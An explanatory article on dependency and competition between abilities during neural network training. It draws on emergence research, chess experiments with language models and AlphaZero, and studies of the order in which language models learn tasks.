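# Dependency and competition between abilities in neural network training

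## What it means for one ability to depend on another or compete with it

An ability (or "capability") is anything that a researcher can measure a model doing, such as naming a legal chess move or adding two numbers. One ability depends on another if, without the second, the model cannot learn the first or learns it much later. One ability competes with another if the growth of the first slows, weakens or displaces the second. Both relations concern how a model develops during training more than its final state.

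### How a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters, called weights. A language model is a network that reads text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training starts from random weights. In each gradient step, a program feeds the network a batch of text and computes the loss, a number that measures how poor the predictions were. For a language model, the loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Finally, it shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run can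 contain more than a hundred thousand gradient steps.

The training procedure doesn't specify which ability should come next. It moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss from their current values, and this alone can make one ability depend on another or compete with it. Dependency can arise when a change to the weights would help only if some other structure were already in place. Until that structure exists, the gradient barely points towards the change, so the change has to come later. Competition can arise when the network already predicts some kind of text fairly well by a crude method. Little loss remains for a better method to remove, so that method may grow slowly or not at all.

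Researchers follow a training run through checkpoints, which are saved copies of the network. The Pythia models, a public family of language models, have 154 checkpoints per run, saved at the start, at each power of two up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. Runs also differ by seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. The same ability appeared at quite different steps in different runs, so a single run supports only limited conclusions.

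Most current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text in layers, each containing several attention heads. For each position in the text, a head scores the positions available to it and brings in information from them in proportion to the scores. Some heads always attend to the previous token, while others attend to tokens in a particular grammatical relation. A circuit is a set of components, such as heads, that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, a model should continue the sequence A B C A B with C. One head can mark each position with the token that came before it, so that C carries the mark "after B". At the final B, a head in a later layer can then find that mark and copy the token there. Each head is of little use for this task without the other.

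### What "emergent" has meant

Much of the evidence on dependency comes from abilities that seem to appear suddenly, and the literature calls these abilities emergent in more than one sense. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, applied the word to an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have. That is a comparison between finished models. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, who studied how a model that fills in blanked-out words picks up grammar, used it for an abrupt change within one training run. They dated such a change by finding the step t at which the slope of a metric f increases most:

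$$\text{break}(f,\Delta)=\arg\max_t\,\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

Here Δ is a fixed number of steps on either side. The formula returns a step for any curve, even a gently bending one, so it can locate a break but can't show whether there was one. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, point out an even looser usage that implies nothing about timing, in which an emergent ability is one that nobody explicitly trained the model to have.

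An ability can seem to appear suddenly at a certain model size because larger models learn it earlier in training. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether Pythia models could continue a repeated string of numbers. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to do it, some runs at smaller sizes never did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. If we compared only the final checkpoints, small models would seem to lack the ability, when some of them may just have been slow to learn it. For questions about dependency, the history within a run is more useful than a comparison across sizes. The basic measurement is an ability's emergence time, the first training step at which accuracy passes a chosen threshold.

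### Definitions by counterfactual

Chen and colleagues put the two relations side by side in a paragraph headed "Dependency and competition". Their example of dependency was finding checkmate, which earlier work had tied to making valid chess moves, and their example of competition was the rivalry of sparse and dense representations on arithmetic tasks. Their own experiment on syntax added a case of each. They left the terms themselves fairly loose. Both become precise as claims about what would have happened in a different run:

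- A is a prerequisite for B if preventing A, with training otherwise unchanged, prevents or delays B.
- A competes with B if preventing A, with training otherwise unchanged, brings B earlier or makes it better.

A can be an ability or something internal to the network, such as a circuit or a strategy (one of several ways to solve the same task).

A claim that ability B depends on ability A, or competes with it, applies to a given training process and may not hold for another. A different data mixture, for example, may let the network learn B without A. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that small models lack the capacity to learn everything their data could teach, so abilities must compete for that capacity, and the starting weights and data order influence which ones the model learns. If so, two abilities that compete in a small network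 could coexist in a large one.

Most of the practical difficulty lies in meeting the condition "with training otherwise unchanged". To prevent A from forming, a researcher has to change the data, the loss or the architecture, and each of those changes affects more than A.

### Four claims that people run together

The claim that ability B depends on ability A may be about the tasks, when the abilities appear, how they are learned, or the finished model. Often, the claim is true in some of these senses but false in others.

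Whether one task contains another depends on how the tasks are defined. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds 38 composite tasks by chaining simpler ones. One of them turns "run" into "RUNNING" by changing the word's grammatical form and then putting it in capitals. The paper stresses that this structure is part of the task design and makes no claim about what happens inside the model. A network could memorise the pair "run" and "RUNNING" without performing either operation.

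Ability A can pass its threshold before ability B for many reasons, so the order in which they emerge does not by itself show that B depends on A. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, reports that language models acquire words in an order that depends primarily on frequency, with common words first. That order does not imply that each common word is a prerequisite for the rarer ones.

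The counterfactual definition of a prerequisite captures what a network needs during learning. This is easy to confuse with what the finished model needs, because ablation, the standard experiment on trained networks, looks like the right test. In an ablation, the researcher switches off part of the network and sees whether B suffers. Barez and colleagues explain that if B suffers, the part is necessary at that checkpoint, but the result doesn't show whether its formation caused B to develop. Chen and colleagues describe how a structure may form early and become vestigial, like the human tailbone, yet be so entangled with other parts that removing it still does damage. Ablation can also miss a structure that the network needed in order to learn B but no longer needs by the end of training.

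Containment can also make the counterfactual definition misleading. If B contains A, preventing A automatically prevents B. A model that cannot produce capitals will never output "RUNNING", whatever else it has learned. Testing whether the rest of B also depends on A requires scoring the parts of B separately. For example, one can measure whether a model kept from learning capitals learns the "-ing" form later than it otherwise would.

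### A ten-step task

Suppose task B has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and A is the ability to carry out one step. If the model does each step correctly with probability p, independently of the others, then it gets B right with probability p to the tenth power.

| Chance of one correct step (A) | Chance of ten correct steps (B) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
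| 0.99 | 0.90 |

As A rises from 0.50 to 0.80, B stays low, reaching only 0.11. When A rises another 0.15, to 0.95, B jumps to 0.60. Each step improved at its own pace, and progress on one step did not help the model learn any other. There is therefore no dependency in learning between the parts, even though B contains A and comes after it. A graph of the two scores could wrongly suggest that mastering A enabled the model to learn B, because A looks well established before B suddenly rises.

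### Are sudden jumps an artefact of the metric?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this arithmetic in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to challenge Wei and colleagues' claim. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly as a negative power of the number of parameters N, so the probability of getting a single token right rises smoothly too. If scoring requires an exact match on an answer of L tokens, accuracy is roughly that probability to the power L, and for long answers it appears to jump as N grows. They acknowledge that tokens are not really independent and use the formula as an approximation.

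Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored existing outputs. On multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers, the performance of GPT-3 models seemed to jump under exact match. The same outputs improved steadily under token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be changed, added or deleted to reach the right answer. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, over 92% of the abilities that annotators had marked as emergent appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only when the right option has the highest probability. A cut-off like the one in the multiple-choice grade can produce a jump without any chain of steps, since an underlying score may rise steadily until it crosses the threshold. They argued only that some reported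 emergent abilities came from the analysis, not that emergent abilities are impossible.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, found the same multiplicative relationship in image generators. They trained the models on pictures of simple objects that varied in shape, colour and size, then asked for combinations missing from the training data. They scored each picture by multiplying three probabilities, one for each property. This score rose sharply late in training, while an additive score rose gradually. The model was slow to learn to change colour, so the low probability for colour kept the product low.

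Their toy model makes the point about dependency explicit. Give each of n basic skills a chance p of being learned at every time step, independently of the rest and with no forgetting. The chance that the model has all n after t steps is

$$P(n)=\big(1-(1-p)^t\big)^n$$

Suppose an ability requires ten skills, and a model has a probability p = 0.1 of learning each missing skill at each step, independently of the others. The chance that it has learned any given skill first exceeds 50% at step 7. The chance that it has learned all ten is then only about 0.15%, and doesn't exceed 50% until step 26. The chance of having the combined ability therefore stays near zero for many steps before it rises, even though the skills are learned independently.

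The two groups use the same mathematics but interpret it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the jump to the scoring rule. Okawa and colleagues attribute it to the task, and they have a point, because a red triangle is no use to someone who asked for a blue one, however well it is drawn. Both explanations can hold even if no skill helps the network learn another.

Later work has shown that the choice of metric explains only some of the sudden improvements reported in language models. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models perform no better than guessing until their training loss falls below a certain value, even when performance is measured with continuous metrics. This is a correlation across models, and because the loss reflects everything a model has learned so far, it cannot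 identify what the model still had to learn before it could do the task.

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of seeds and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the runs split into a cluster that succeeded and a cluster that failed, with few in between. The split remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous score based on the loss. A model family can therefore seem to jump in ability when a run at one size fails and a run at the next size up succeeds, even though the probability of success rises gradually with size. This is a problem for both of the original camps, because individual outcomes really are all-or-nothing, yet the ability need not switch on at a particular size.

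Within single training runs, Baherwani and colleagues saw the probability of the correct token stay very low and then leap between neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is a steep function of a network's internal scores, so the leap alone is weak evidence of a specific change inside the network. But they also copied attention patterns in at most 16 heads from the checkpoint after the leap into the one before it. This recovered most of the difference, which indicates that something specific inside the network had changed.

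Accuracy can also drop suddenly during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model saw worked examples of simple sums with the answers 1, 2, 3, followed by a sum whose answer broke the pattern. Accuracy on one such test was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Swings of this kind persisted when the researchers compared probabilities instead of counting right answers. The swings are well documented, but the proposed explanation is still a conjecture. Wen, Wu and colleagues suggest that general circuits and shallow pattern-matching circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which prevail.

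As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues judge that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, and that nobody can yet say in general which jumps reflect a real change of mechanism. They also cite work in which many heads changed gradually but their combined effect was abrupt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump survives a change of metric, prompt and subset of questions, and whether a mechanism lies behind it. These checks are useful for assessing jumps, but the shape of a curve can't show whether one ability depends on another, because independent skills can produce a sharp rise and a true prerequisite can have a gradual effect.

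### How researchers look for these relations

Four kinds of test recur in the literature, each with its own main confound.

- A researcher can record emergence times and check whether A precedes B in run after run, but A may come first merely because it is easier or more common in the data.
- Removing the training signal for A, by deleting the examples that teach it or dropping its share of the loss, shows whether B then suffers, though the same examples may have been teaching B directly.
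- Suppression adds a penalty to the loss that keeps A's internal structure from forming, and the penalty may harm other computations that rely on the same heads.
- Supplying the missing part, by building A into the architecture or copying it from a later checkpoint, shows whether B arrives sooner, but the supplied part may bring some of B along with it.

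## Chess: from legal moves to finding checkmate

Chen and colleagues' chess example comes from checkmate-in-one, a task in BIG-Bench. The model reads the moves of a chess game up to a point where the side to move can give checkmate, and must name the mating move. It isn't shown the board, so it must work out from the moves where every piece stands. A move gives checkmate if it attacks the enemy king and leaves the opponent no legal reply that ends the attack.

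Only large models found checkmate reliably. According to Chen and colleagues, smaller models had already been getting steadily better at suggesting valid moves as size increased. The researchers who noticed this proposed that finding checkmate depends on the ability to make valid moves. Their observation compares models of different sizes, not checkpoints of one training run, and it involves no intervention.

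### The part that is true by definition

A mating move is always legal. A model's score on mates therefore can't exceed its rate of legal moves, whatever it has learned. Let L be the probability that the model's answer is a legal move, and q the probability that a legal answer gives mate. Then

$$P(\text{mate}) = L \times q$$

The dependence on L is a matter of logic, like the dependence of "RUNNING" on capital letters. The open question is whether learning which moves are legal also raises q, by helping a network choose the right one among them.

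Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, one of which gives mate. A model that picks at random among the legal moves has q = 1/30. It scores 1.7% if half its answers are legal, and about 3.3% if all of them are (L = 1). Raising the score from 3.3% to 100% requires raising q.

q may also depend on the rules, because verifying a mate means ruling out every legal reply, which requires knowing the opponent's legal moves as well as one's own. But a network could also recognise common mating patterns without checking any replies, and so might find many mates despite a poor grasp of the rules elsewhere on the board.

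*Galactica* (2022), which describes a family of language models for science, reports checkmate-in-one scores for five model sizes. The models' training data included 19,426 chess games, and the test presented the board as text.

| Parameters | Mates found |
|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.54% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.43% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.77% |
| 30 billion | 1.29% |
| 120 billion | 3.03% |

None of these models scores higher than random choice among 30 legal moves would. If the share of moves that were legal had risen from 16% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, and every model had chosen at random among the legal moves, the smallest and largest models would have had the same scores as those observed. So the upward trend is no evidence that the larger models knew anything about checkmate.

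The quantity q can also change a lot while knowledge of the rules stays fixed. *ChessGPT* (2023) took a general language model of 2.8 billion parameters and trained it further on chess games and writing about chess. In one test, the model received a game and the square of the piece about to move, and had to name a square that the piece could legally reach. Before the chess training, it got between 23% and 52% of these right on real games, depending on their length, and found no mates. Afterwards it got at least 97% right and found 26.5% of the mates. When the prompt included a hint that the side to move could checkmate in one, it found 71.4%. The weights were the same with and without the hint, so ignorance of the rules can't explain the difference. Presumably the model was imitating human games, where the next move is usually not mate, and the hint indicated which kind of move to produce.

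### Legality and mates as training data grows

Fauber (2024), in *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, used the same problems to measure how often a model's moves were legal and how often they were solutions. He fine-tuned copies of OPT-125M, a general language model with 125 million parameters, on different numbers of positions from published games, each paired with the move White played. He then tested each copy on 1,000 problems in which White could give check or checkmate in one move. The last column is the solution rate divided by the legality rate.

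| Training examples | Legal moves | Legal moves giving check or mate | Share of legal moves that solved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16% | 1% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 33% | 6% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 52% | 10% | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 12% | 20% |

The first row is rough because 1% is a rounded figure. From 10,000 examples to a million, the share of moves that were legal nearly doubled, and so did the share of problems solved, while the share of legal moves that solved the problem barely changed. Over that range, learning the rules better let the model use its existing skill at choosing moves more often but did little to improve that skill. Check is much easier to give than mate, and several moves in a position may give check, so the 3.3% baseline doesn't apply here.

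Fauber also let the million-example model answer each problem up to 100 times, with more randomness in its sampling, until it produced a legal move. Over 99% of its final answers were then legal, and 24% gave check or mate. Based on the table, that second figure would have been about 20% if only legality had changed, so the product of L and q accounts for most of the gain. Even with nearly all its moves legal, the model left about three quarters of the problems unsolved.

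Models trained on few examples often proposed illegal moves to reach check or mate, more often than they proposed legal moves that did. He concluded that they had learned the objective of the game before its rules, the reverse of the usual order. This goes a little too far, because an illegal move can't deliver mate. The finding shows at most that the models had learned what a mating move tends to look like.

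The experiment also gives reason to doubt that "making legal moves" is a single ability. After training on a million examples, the model made legal moves nearly every time in positions from ordinary games, some of which shared openings with the training data, but only about 60% of the time on the mating problems. Anyone claiming that finding checkmate depends on making legal moves therefore has to specify which positions those moves are made in.

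### AlphaZero's order of concepts

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself, can be used to study the order in which abilities develop within one training run. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses both to look ahead, and the network then trains on the moves and results of the resulting games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) follows the network over a million gradient steps.

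Legal moves came very early. The first training positions came from random games, which the training process used up in under 250 steps, and from these the network began to put most of its probability on legal moves. Later concepts don't show up so directly in the output, so McGrath and colleagues used probes. A concept, in their sense, is any function c that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the opponent threatens mate in one and 0 if not. The probe tries to predict c from z, the list of 16,384 numbers that one layer of the network computes for that position:

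$$\hat{c} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b$$

For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts this sum into a probability. A penalty during fitting pushes most of the weights **w** to zero, which limits how much of the concept the probe can compute by itself. The researchers fitted a separate probe for every concept, layer and checkpoint, using positions from human games, and scored it on positions not used for fitting. As controls, they fitted probes to the raw board and to random targets. If accuracy rises between two checkpoints, the network's internal representation must have changed, since the positions and the probing method stayed the same.

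Probes recovered the mate-threat concept accurately, and more accurately from later layers than from earlier ones. The network therefore represented at least one future move by the opponent, which is the kind of information needed to verify a checkmate.

McGrath and colleagues used a different regression to study the order in which the network learned material and mobility. They predicted the network's estimate of the winner from a handful of concepts and tracked each concept's weight over training. Material, roughly the value of the pieces each side has left, began to matter at 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) mattered from 32,000 steps onwards. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that the network learned material mainly between steps 10,000 and 30,000, and that mobility entered progressively in the same period. They claim very little about dependency,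 saying it is "plausible" that a basic grasp of material should come before a rudimentary sense that mobility is an advantage.

The caution is right because the overlap in time makes the order somewhat unclear. Even a clear order would be easy to explain, since the network can count pieces directly from its input but has to compute mobility. The probes also measure correlation, as McGrath and colleagues stress. A probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept, and it can't show that the network uses what the probe finds.

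Material could still be a real prerequisite in AlphaZero, however, because the network learns from games it plays itself. While both sides are giving away pieces, the better opening or the more active position hardly affects who wins, so the results contain little information about either. McGrath and colleagues suggest something like this for openings, where sound moves lead to tangible advantages only once the network can evaluate pieces well enough. Standard openings did appear later, between steps 25,000 and 60,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, saw a similar progression in games between checkpoints before he had seen the measurements. In his assessment, the version at 16,000 steps evaluated exchanges poorly, the one at 32,000 evaluated material well, and the one at 64,000 handled king safety better. This mechanism, if it is real, depends on self-play.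 A network trained on grandmasters' games would get informative examples of mobility from the first step, and might not need to learn material first.

### Teaching board facts or teaching good moves

If legality and other board facts are prerequisites for good play, it seems sensible to teach them first. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, come closest to testing this. They started with Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, a general language model that named a legal move only 8% of the time. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to reproduce given answers. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote out its reasoning and a final answer, a program scored the answer, and training made high-scoring responses more likely.

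Only the fine-tuning data differed between the main runs. Each used 15 million tokens, followed by reinforcement learning on 8,000 problems, split evenly between four tasks: playing a move, picking the best of five moves, picking the worst of five, and listing a piece's legal moves. Four of the data sets matter most here:

- Worked answers were written-out solutions from a larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which the researchers kept only if they were good enough. This run is the natural baseline.
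- Board facts were short questions with computed answers, such as whether a move is legal, whether a king is in check, or how many moves a piece has.
- Best move gave a position and a chess engine's preferred move, with no reasoning.
- Best line gave the next four to six moves of best play and the resulting change in the engine's evaluation.

The table shows results after reinforcement learning, with untrained Qwen and two larger models for comparison. "Rank" is the average quality of the legal moves the model played, from 0 for the worst available to 1 for the best. Choosing legal moves at random would score about 0.5. The checkmate results come from 600 deliberately unusual positions.

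| Model or training data | Legal moves | Rank | Board-fact questions | Mates found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no chess training | 8% | 0.56 | 31.6% | 0.0% |
| Worked answers | 73% | 0.60 | 32.2% | 2.0% |
| Board facts | 72% | 0.54 | 58.0% | 3.7% |
| Best move | 93% | 0.71 | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| Best line | 85% | 0.63 | 37.2% | 8.2% |
| Largest run, mixed data | 98% | 0.83 | 82.3% | 14.8% |
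| Llama 4 Maverick | 42% | 0.62 | 46.7% | 14.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94% | 0.66 | 99.5% | 78.3% |

The board-facts run learned its board facts but played legal moves only about as often as the baseline, and its moves were slightly worse. The best-move run was barely better than untrained Qwen at answering the factual questions, yet it played legal moves far more often. Dionisopoulos and colleagues explain that predicting a strong move, the harder task, requires a network to represent much of the board, so the board facts form along the way. The largest run fits that explanation. Its score on board-fact questions rose from 59.3% to 82.3% during reinforcement learning, which did not include those questions, though it did include listing legal moves.

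This shows that board knowledge needn't come from separate lessons. It doesn't settle whether that knowledge is a prerequisite, because the best-move run may have had it without being able to express it in answers. The separate lessons may also have spent too many tokens on easy facts. In a side experiment with a smaller model, the question of who was ahead in material took up 29% of the board-facts tokens, and after training the model predicted almost 97% of those tokens with near certainty. Questions about legality made up only 14% of the tokens, and the model was that sure of a quarter of them. Training only on the hard facts might work better. Adding a little of nearly every data type helped overall. It raised the share of mates found by the best-line run from 8.2% to 13.5%, but lowered the best-move run's share from 6.0% to 5.0%. The mixtures changed several ingredients at once, so the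 overall gain can't be credited to the board facts in particular.

The last column is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which learning to play legal moves enables a model to find checkmates. Maverick made legal moves less than half as often as the largest Qwen run but found almost as many mates. gpt-oss-120b made legal moves slightly less often than that run but found five times as many mates. The researchers measured legality on ordinary positions and mates on strange ones, which weakens the comparison, but the choice of positions alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

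In one further run, reinforcement learning consisted only of playing moves. Legal moves rose from 34% to 82%, while mates fell from 4.2% to 0.7%. More than half of the model's answers were trivial, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board or shuffling a rook, and its average rank was 0.52, about the same as random legal play. This looks more like competition than dependency, with easy legal moves displacing the search for good ones.

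Three measures taken after fine-tuning predicted how well a model would do after reinforcement learning: its average score on the four tasks, the share of moves mentioned in its reasoning that were legal, and the quality of that reasoning as judged by another language model. A high share of legal moves seems to make a model a good starting point for reinforcement learning, but teaching the rules first was not the best way to achieve it. Training on board facts brought the share to only 39%, against 41% for best-move training and 53% for the mixture built around best moves. The prediction is a correlation across runs with different data, so better data may have improved both the early measure and the final result.

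After best-move training, the model's written reasoning stopped matching its answers during reinforcement learning. For example, a model might discuss king and rook moves and then push a pawn it had never mentioned. In the scaled-up runs, the judged quality of the reasoning fell from 5.0 to 2.2 out of 10 after best-move training but stayed at about 5 after best-line training. This result covers a single base model.

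A staged curriculum can still be part of a very strong system. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a language model to a chess network that already played at a near-superhuman level. They trained the connection in four stages: reading the current board, finding its legal moves, reading the board after a sequence of moves, and finding the legal moves there. After further training, their model, QUEEN, reached an estimated rating of 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster. But the chess network already contained the chess knowledge, and the stages taught the language model to extract it. After only the curriculum and a first round of training on written explanations, the model still recommended weak and illegal moves, so being able to answer questions about legal moves was evidently not enough to make it play them. Bhaskar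 and colleagues attribute the bad moves to the small number of explanations and the limited strength of the model that wrote them.

### Current models

The best general models now almost never break the rules. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard, records how often a model's first attempt at a move is legal. In late 2026 the figure was 99.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning effort, 99.5% for GPT-6 Astra at high effort and 98.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. Models that make legal moves at similar rates can differ widely in playing strength. GPT-6 Astra was rated 1996, while gpt-oss-120b at high effort, with 99.2% legal moves, was rated 681. A program that picks legal moves at random is rated 400. Many older models are rated below it, partly because chessbenchllm allows only one retry after an illegal move before the model forfeits the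 game.

Most models play chess poorly even when they can look up the legal moves. *LLM Chess* (2025) tested over 50 models and let them ask for a list of legal moves during play. Only the strongest reasoning models could consistently beat an opponent that moved at random.

*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) reports that three models from 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solve 96%, 84% and 16% of mate-in-one puzzles, respectively. On the leaderboard, which is a different test, Sonnet 4.5 plays a legal move at the first attempt about 91% of the time. If that rate were similar on the mating puzzles, its q would be about 18%. Sonnet 4.5 would then find mate far less often than its knowledge of the rules would allow, though still well above the rate expected from choosing blindly among 30 moves.

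## The order in which language models acquire abilities

Liu and colleagues tracked how general language models performed on 91 tasks during training to test what they call the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that models acquire abilities in a stable order, learning the parts of a task before the whole, even though nobody sorts the training text from easy to hard.

### The Implicit Curriculum experiment

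The 53 simple tasks include copying a string, giving the plural of a noun, translating a word, naming a country's capital, doing short sums and answering questions about a one-sentence story. The 38 composite tasks chain simple operations. An answer counts only if it is exactly right. The models come from four families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia) and have between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints of each, taken from at most the first trillion tokens of training.

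In one composite task, the model sees a few solved examples, such as "run" becoming "RUNNING", and then has to put a new word into its "-ing" form and in capitals. For "write", it has to drop the final "e" to get "WRITING". The composite has two simpler "parent" tasks, one that requires only the "-ing" form and one that requires only capital letters. The emergence time of each of the three tasks is the point in training when the model reaches 80% accuracy on it. The hypothesis predicts that the composite will not emerge before either parent.

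The models acquired abilities in a similar order. They learned early to copy and to work out whom a pronoun refers to in an easy sentence. Next came changing the case of letters, then plurals and "-ing" forms, then translation, and finally many harder tasks and composites. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two models acquire the tasks in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Across the 45 pairs of the ten models, the mean correlation was 0.81, with a range from 0.64, between the smallest Pythia model and the largest OLMo-2 model, to 0.93. Amber and Crystal, two LLM360 models of the same size, had a correlation of 0.87 although one learned mainly from natural language and the other from data weighted towards code, so the order doesn't depend on one particular data mixture.

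The evidence that models learn component abilities before the composite abilities that combine them is more mixed. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the composite ability emerged no earlier than either component. It emerged before one component in 19 comparisons (a weak inversion) and before both in 3 (a strong inversion).

### What the inversions mean

The 54 cases in the expected order are weaker evidence than they seem. Ties count as successes, and they are likely when checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart. Twelve of the 38 composites end by spelling the result backwards, which the models usually got wrong throughout training. A composite that never emerges can't emerge earlier than predicted, so any of these twelve included in the count would fit the prediction without testing it.

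A composite ability also tends to appear after its parents because their success probabilities multiply, as in the ten-step task. If it combines two independent, equally accurate operations, the model reaches 80% on the composite only when it reaches about 89% on each operation. This favours the expected order even if learning the operations doesn't help the model combine them.

The inversions are more puzzling, because a model that reliably produces "WRITING" can evidently put that word in capitals and so should pass a test of capitals. Part of the explanation is that a simple task may not test quite the same operation as the composite. The capitals task asks for single letters, such as "B" for "b", whereas the composite needs a whole word, so the simple task is easier. All three strong inversions involve the task of giving a first letter, where the mismatch makes the simple task harder.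 It uses phrases such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites need the first letter of a single word.

A model may also reach the right answer without using the operation that the task was designed to require. In one composite task, the model must reverse a word and give the first letter of the result. For "Afghanistan" the answer is "n", the last letter of the original word, so a model can learn to give it without learning to reverse words.

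Liu and colleagues call a task a "prerequisite" if they built it into another task. The inversions show that such a task can't be assumed to be necessary for learning the other, since models learned some tasks that nominally contain the first-letter task without first passing the first-letter test. Learning the component skills may not be enough to combine them, either. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes language models with frozen weights that acquired new skills through small blocks of learned input. Skills that worked well individually did not reliably work together, and success depended on which skills were combined. Some new skills did combine accurately with operations that the models already knew and had encountered while learning them.

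### Why the choice of threshold matters

Agreement between models depends on how one defines emergence. Liu and colleagues also tried a relative definition, under which a task emerges when the model reaches a given fraction of its own best score on it. The figures below are mean correlations across 36 pairs of models. For these figures, the fixed 80% threshold also required the score to hold for three consecutive checkpoints.

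| Threshold | Fixed accuracy | Fraction of the model's best score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Suppose a small model never translates more than 10% of words correctly, while a large one reaches 90%. If a model acquires translation when it reaches half of its best score, the small model needs only 5%, which it may reach at the first checkpoint, while the large model needs 45%. The two emergence times then describe very different levels of skill, so comparing them makes little sense. Liu and colleagues explain the drop this way, and suggest that passing a fixed threshold may mark when a circuit for the task starts to work.

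But fixed thresholds can also inflate agreement. Tasks that a model never masters all tie for last place in its ranking. If most models fail the same tasks, their rankings will agree at the bottom even if they learned the other tasks in different orders. Some of the 0.81 therefore probably comes from models failing the same tasks rather than learning the others in the same order.

### Predicting a learning curve from function vectors

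Liu and colleagues then asked whether tasks that a model represents similarly also have similar learning curves. They represented each task by a function vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the network computes when it performs the task. To obtain one, they gave the model prompts containing solved examples, recorded the internal state of one layer just before the model answered, and averaged these states over the prompts it answered correctly. For the largest OLMo-2 model, they averaged the outputs of selected attention heads instead.

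They next held out one composite and estimated its learning curve from the curves of the other tasks. With $a_j(t)$ for the accuracy on task j at step t, the estimate for the held-out composite c is

$$\hat a_c(t)=\sum_j w_j\,a_j(t),\qquad \mathbf{w}=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_c$$

The matrix K holds the similarities between the function vectors of the other tasks, and $\mathbf{k}_c$ holds their similarities to the vector of c. The constant λ keeps the weights from becoming extreme. The estimated curve is a weighted combination of the other tasks' curves, with weights that depend only on the function vectors and stay the same throughout training.

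The squared correlation (R²) between the estimated and actual curves averaged between 0.68 and 0.84 over 26 composite tasks, depending on the model. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, R² was 0.99 for translating French into English and then capitalising the result, but 0.51 for the same task from English into French.

The estimates were worse when the blend could include only simple tasks. The average error in accuracy rose in all nine models tested, from about 11 percentage points to 24. R² fell in seven of them but rose slightly in the other two. R² can rise even when the error grows because it measures whether a curve has the right shape, regardless of its height.

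Liu and colleagues call the loss of accuracy a composition bottleneck, meaning that composites share something their components lack. This could be a real skill of chaining operations, or it could be that both steps have to succeed, which keeps a composite's score below those of its parts. Leaving out the other composites also removes some near-duplicates. For example, the composite that turns "child" into "CHILDREN" may well be the best guide to learning "WRITING".

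The method reconstructs learning curves, which could save a researcher from running some tests. It can't predict that an ability is about to appear, because a composite task has a function vector only if the model already answers some of its prompts correctly, and the estimate for step t uses the other tasks' scores at that same step.

### Looking for advance signs of an ability

Billa (2026), in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, tested whether changes inside a network come before the ability they relate to. He trained small transformers, with 405,000 to 85 million parameters, on a mixture of eight algorithmic tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. His main measure was the effective rank of the network's internal states. If a share $p_i$ of the total variation (measured by singular values) lies along direction i, then

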